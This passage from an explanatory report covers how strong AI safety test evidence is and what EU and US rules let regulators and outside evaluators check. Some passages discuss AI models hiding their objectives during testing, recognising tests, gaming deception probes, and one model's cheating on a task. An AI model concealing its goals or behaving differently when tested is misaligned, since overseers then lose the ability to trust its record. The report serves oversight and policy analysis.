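| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

An upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is too high to be useful, and METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Quoting only the 11.3 hours in a safety case would suggest far more precision than METR had. The safety case should say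 that the measurement failed and give the other evidence behind METR's conclusion.

### Evidence for common harms and for rare ones

Ordinary safety tests are still useful, and Kaur criticises people who call them worthless. At a million requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 harmful replies daily. A developer needs only 299 tests with no failures to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, provided the tests are independent and resemble real use. For harms this common, a large, realistic test with no failures is strong evidence, and a reviewer should need a specific reason to doubt it.

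Testing for a severe harm is justified even when the harm is too rare for tests to measure its rate, because a test can still refute a claim about it. For example, if a safety case relies on the claim that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, one confirmed success by a red team refutes that claim.

A claim that a severe harm is very rare needs evidence other than testing. Kaur advises developers to state that no test of feasible size can establish such a claim and to name the evidence they are relying on instead. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same view from studying aircraft, where confidence that a system has no dangerous fault can support predictions over periods far longer than any test. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice is evidence that a fault is absent, not that the failure rate is below a particular figure, and they criticise standards that mix the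 two.

Reviewers rarely have such evidence about the insides of language models, so reasons from outside the model may be stronger. An AI system with no connection to a power station can't shut it down, however often it tries. Reviewers can and should check directly that there is no connection, because people also assumed that Anthropic's contractor filters were in place when they were missing.

When neither tests nor other evidence is enough, Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest choices. People can deploy the system knowing that their confidence is limited, not deploy it, or relax the requirement, at least for early use. They regarded relaxing the requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

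## What regulators and outside reviewers can require and check

Governments have begun to take part in that decision. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. The European rules go furthest on the quality of evidence, but even they let developers choose how to report its strength.

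### The European Code of Practice

The relevant commitments are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It is for developers of the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people build weapons. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed.

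Signatories commit to testing with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test, external validity means that they are a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere, and reproducibility means that other people can get the same results. According to the glossary, developers may show internal validity through, for example, "large enough sample sizes" and "measuring statistical significance and statistical power".

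Power is the chance that a test finds a problem that exists, so stating it would distinguish the two systems in the running example. System A's 60 tests had only a 6% chance of exposing a failure rate of 0.1%, while system B's 6,000 had a 99.8% chance. But the glossary gives sample size and power only as examples and sets no minimum for either, and the chapter doesn't mention confidence intervals.

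Developers have even more freedom in how they express the risk itself, which can be expressed as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats". The examples include "moderate" and "probability: unlikely", both without a range. One developer could therefore submit a probability distribution and another only the word "unlikely", which climate scientists and intelligence analysts define differently.

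The chapter allows for doubt mainly through a safety margin. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, the margin must account for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. Examples include tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and deactivated safeguards, as with Anthropic's missing contractor filters. A developer with few tests should presumably leave a wider margin, but the chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and gives no formula for its size.

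Before release, the developer normally sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which amounts to a safety case. The report must give "a detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". That description resembles both a list of defeaters that haven't yet come true and the critical evidence that METR asked Anthropic to identify.

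The Model Report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, an account of how the developer scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can reliably reveal only common errors. If an automatic grader wrongly passed 1% of replies, five random replies would include one of its mistakes about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 299 random replies would include a mistake about 95% of the time.

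Weak testing could help a developer in one case. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one is exempt from some requirements, including outside testing. To qualify, it must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". Suppose the earlier model's true accuracy on dangerous tasks is 50% and the new model's is 60%. If each were tested on its own random set of 60 questions, the new model would still score no higher about 15% of the time. With 6,000 questions each, this would almost never happen. The developer must allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so the AI Office would have grounds to reject a comparison based on 60 questions.

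### What the AI Office can inspect

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. An outsider may therefore lack the test counts needed to recompute a bound, even when the regulator has them.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the AI Office's powers to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission's evaluators ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer might see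 the test questions and train its next model on them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The AI Office used its powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received them. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Nemko Digital adds that the Commission asked what access outside evaluators had and how developers had followed up their recommendations.

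Those questions are about who examined a model and what happened afterwards. A developer could answer them fully without revealing whether a clean result came from 60 tests or 6,000. If the Office finds a developer's information insufficient, it can test the model itself.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out its main duties. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses risk thresholds and applies safeguards. Before deploying a new model, it must also publish a report summarising the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. The article describes no requirement to report a sample size, an interval or a statement of confidence.

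New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* lists transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and again mentions no statistical requirements. Under either law, a developer could apparently report that "our tests found no dangerous capability" whether it had run 60 tests or 6,000.

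Violations of SB 53 carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each, including for materially false statements about compliance. Publishing a false test count might therefore lead to a penalty, but leaving the count out is not a false statement.

Assessments of SB 53 differ on how much this flexibility matters. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

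*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Early rules could entrench bad methods, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The study also argues that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, and says the state still has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be. If the law's purpose is to produce evidence, summaries without test counts partly defeat that purpose, because policymakers can't tell how much weight to give them.

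Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California has instead started by regulating the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a covered audit report must include its scope, results and supporting documentation, and that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work. California doesn't require developers to commission an audit, but that could change. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations, released by Governor Newsom in November, for baseline standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing.

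### What a reviewer needs

To check a stated strength of evidence, a reviewer needs the test plan, the exact version of the model and the raw results of every run. The plan should fix the threshold, the number of tests, the stopping rule and the grading rule, and it should be dated before the tests. Otherwise, the reviewer can't tell whether the developer chose a threshold to fit the results.

The record of every run protects against selective reporting. If a system fails on 5% of requests and its developer runs 20 separate batches of 60 tests, there is a 61% chance that at least one batch will contain no failures. The developer could report that batch alone as "0 failures in 60", but the full record would show about 60 failures in 1,200 tests.

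Reviewers can use the model version to check whether the evidence comes from the model now in use. With the raw results (the prompts, replies and grades), they can regrade a sample and see how many prompts are rewordings of one another.

| What the reviewer needs | What the EU Code gives the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Test plan fixed in advance | Criteria for acceptable risk, which the developer must confirm at least two weeks before release but possibly after testing |
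| Every run, including discarded ones | All results "relevant" to the risks, with the developer deciding first what is relevant |
| Exact version of the model | A description of each version and its scores, with updates after material changes |
| Raw results | Five random samples per relevant test, and more on request |

With all four items, reviewers can recompute an upper bound or a subjective-logic triplet. They can also recompute a Bayesian probability if the developer states the prior. They can compare an assurance level with the list of tasks it requires. They can't recompute a phrase such as "very low", so they have to judge the evidence themselves, as METR did. To check a claim that no credible doubt remains, they have to look for doubts, which took the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case about four person-months.

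A complete record still might not explain the developer's choices. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 30 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 40. Its score is 70% by OpenAI's rule, 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if testers leave them out. OpenAI's choice is cautious and the company disclosed it, but a reader who compared the 70% with another developer's 30% could be badly misled.

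Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why. The Office could then identify and challenge consistent outliers without prescribing the answers. The taxonomy would help most if developers also reported how their results would change under other choices, as METR did when it scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways.

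### What behavioural tests can establish

Outside reviewers cannot verify some safety claims even with complete records. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compared 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks with what outside evaluators can check. Behavioural tests examine only what a model does. They consider these tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability or to bound its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objectives, because a model that hides its objectives during testing leaves the same record as one that has none. In Kaur's terms, a clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many tests the developer runs.

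| Can outsiders check the claims with the access they have? | Instruments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Routinely for some claims, partly for others | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify toolkit |
| Partly, if developers grant special access | 16 | EU Code of Practice, South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| No, for the most serious claims | 3 | SB 53, California's vetoed SB 1047 |
| Not rated | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

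These ratings are a rough guide. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts, and they acknowledge that some ratings depend on their view of what evaluators should be able to obtain. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. They rate SB 53 worse than the EU's rules for the most advanced models, although by their own coding both rely on behavioural tests and documents. They do so because they read SB 53 as calling for claims about hidden objectives, but a developer's main duty under it is to disclose its own assessment. Their distinction between kinds of claim is sounder than the individual ratings.

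A proposed pilot would add evidence from inside the model to support the harder claims. Some of this evidence would come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In one study cited in the proposal, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A developer would also have to identify the components responsible for the safe behaviour and show that they emerged during safety training.

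The pilot's rules would be useful for ordinary tests too. An independent body would set minimum thresholds before the evaluation, and the developer and evaluator could agree to make them stricter but not looser. The evaluator would repeat the analysis within a fixed computing budget, so that neither side could keep searching for a result it liked. It would publish the verdict whether or not the developer's findings held up.

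Seth and Sankarapu accept that a probe might give repeatable results without detecting the property that matters, and that developers could train models to satisfy the probe. They think the simpler parts of the method are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full method is not yet feasible for the largest models. If the pilot failed, they would want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

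### Access on the developers' terms

Evaluators can run such checks only if they have access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared these staff to the examiners who work inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

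| | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms for METR | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's terms for its four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| EU Code, for evaluators after release | The most capable released version and the matching version with the fewest safeguards | The developer can delay or block it for at most 30 business days, except where a longer delay is exceptionally necessary |

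METR's broad access at Anthropic lets it investigate a concern across different parts of the company. An assessor with an agreed scope may be unable to do this, and the developer helps decide which claims it can test. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of using four organisations with different methods, which are less likely to all miss the same problem. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

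In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to rely on METR's reputation instead of examining the evidence themselves. The AI Office's right to an unredacted Model Report partly solves this, since a public body can check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

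Developers can also withdraw voluntary access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then committed to embedded evaluators a few days later. Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another concern. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine. The EU Code requires independent evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer, and the European Commission is working out detailed requirements for their independence and qualifications.

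### Whether to prescribe a format

Supporters of a mandatory format argue that if developers choose what to report, nobody will be able to compare their reports, and developers will tend to leave out whatever looks bad. Kaur found that frontier developers' public documents rarely give exact numbers of both failures and tests, which lends this argument some support.

When a self-driving car operator keeps its mileage private, the public can't work out its crash rate. A rule requiring operators to publish their mileage would fix this without specifying how safe the cars must be.

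Opponents fear that developers will fill in the form without thinking about the risk, or will design their systems to pass. Seth and Sankarapu warn that any verification protocol creates pressure to optimise for passing it. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI models that recognise tests could cause the same problem without anyone intending it.

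A format could also become outdated. Martino Lena supports a common taxonomy but thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards for a technology that changes so fast. A benchmark might stop distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones within a year, while developers kept reporting it because the law required it.

Medicine has the most useful evidence on fixing a test plan in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 did. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but we would expect such a drop if researchers had previously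 chosen outcomes after seeing the data.

These examples are a reason to require developers to report facts about their tests rather than reach a pass mark. If a rule requires the number of tests, the number of failures, the system version and the date of the test plan, developers gain little by tailoring a system to it. They could still inflate the number of tests by rewording prompts, so the rule would also have to require the number of distinct original prompts. Reporting is less likely to become box-ticking when reviewers can check the facts against the raw results than when developers only have to state that testing was rigorous.

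Governments may borrow such rules from other fields. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that countries tend to adopt independent evaluation from financial supervision and data protection. Draft laws in Nigeria and Kenya would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and Singapore has proposed a baseline set of required safety tests.

A standard table of test counts will work better for some claims than for others. Seth and Sankarapu argue that aviation and medical devices are easier to regulate than AI because people better understand how they fail, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions they meet. The table would suit a claim that a model refuses 99.9% of a defined set of requests. For a claim that a model has no hidden objectives, it could make weak evidence look strong, unless the developer also had to state what the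 tests could not detect.
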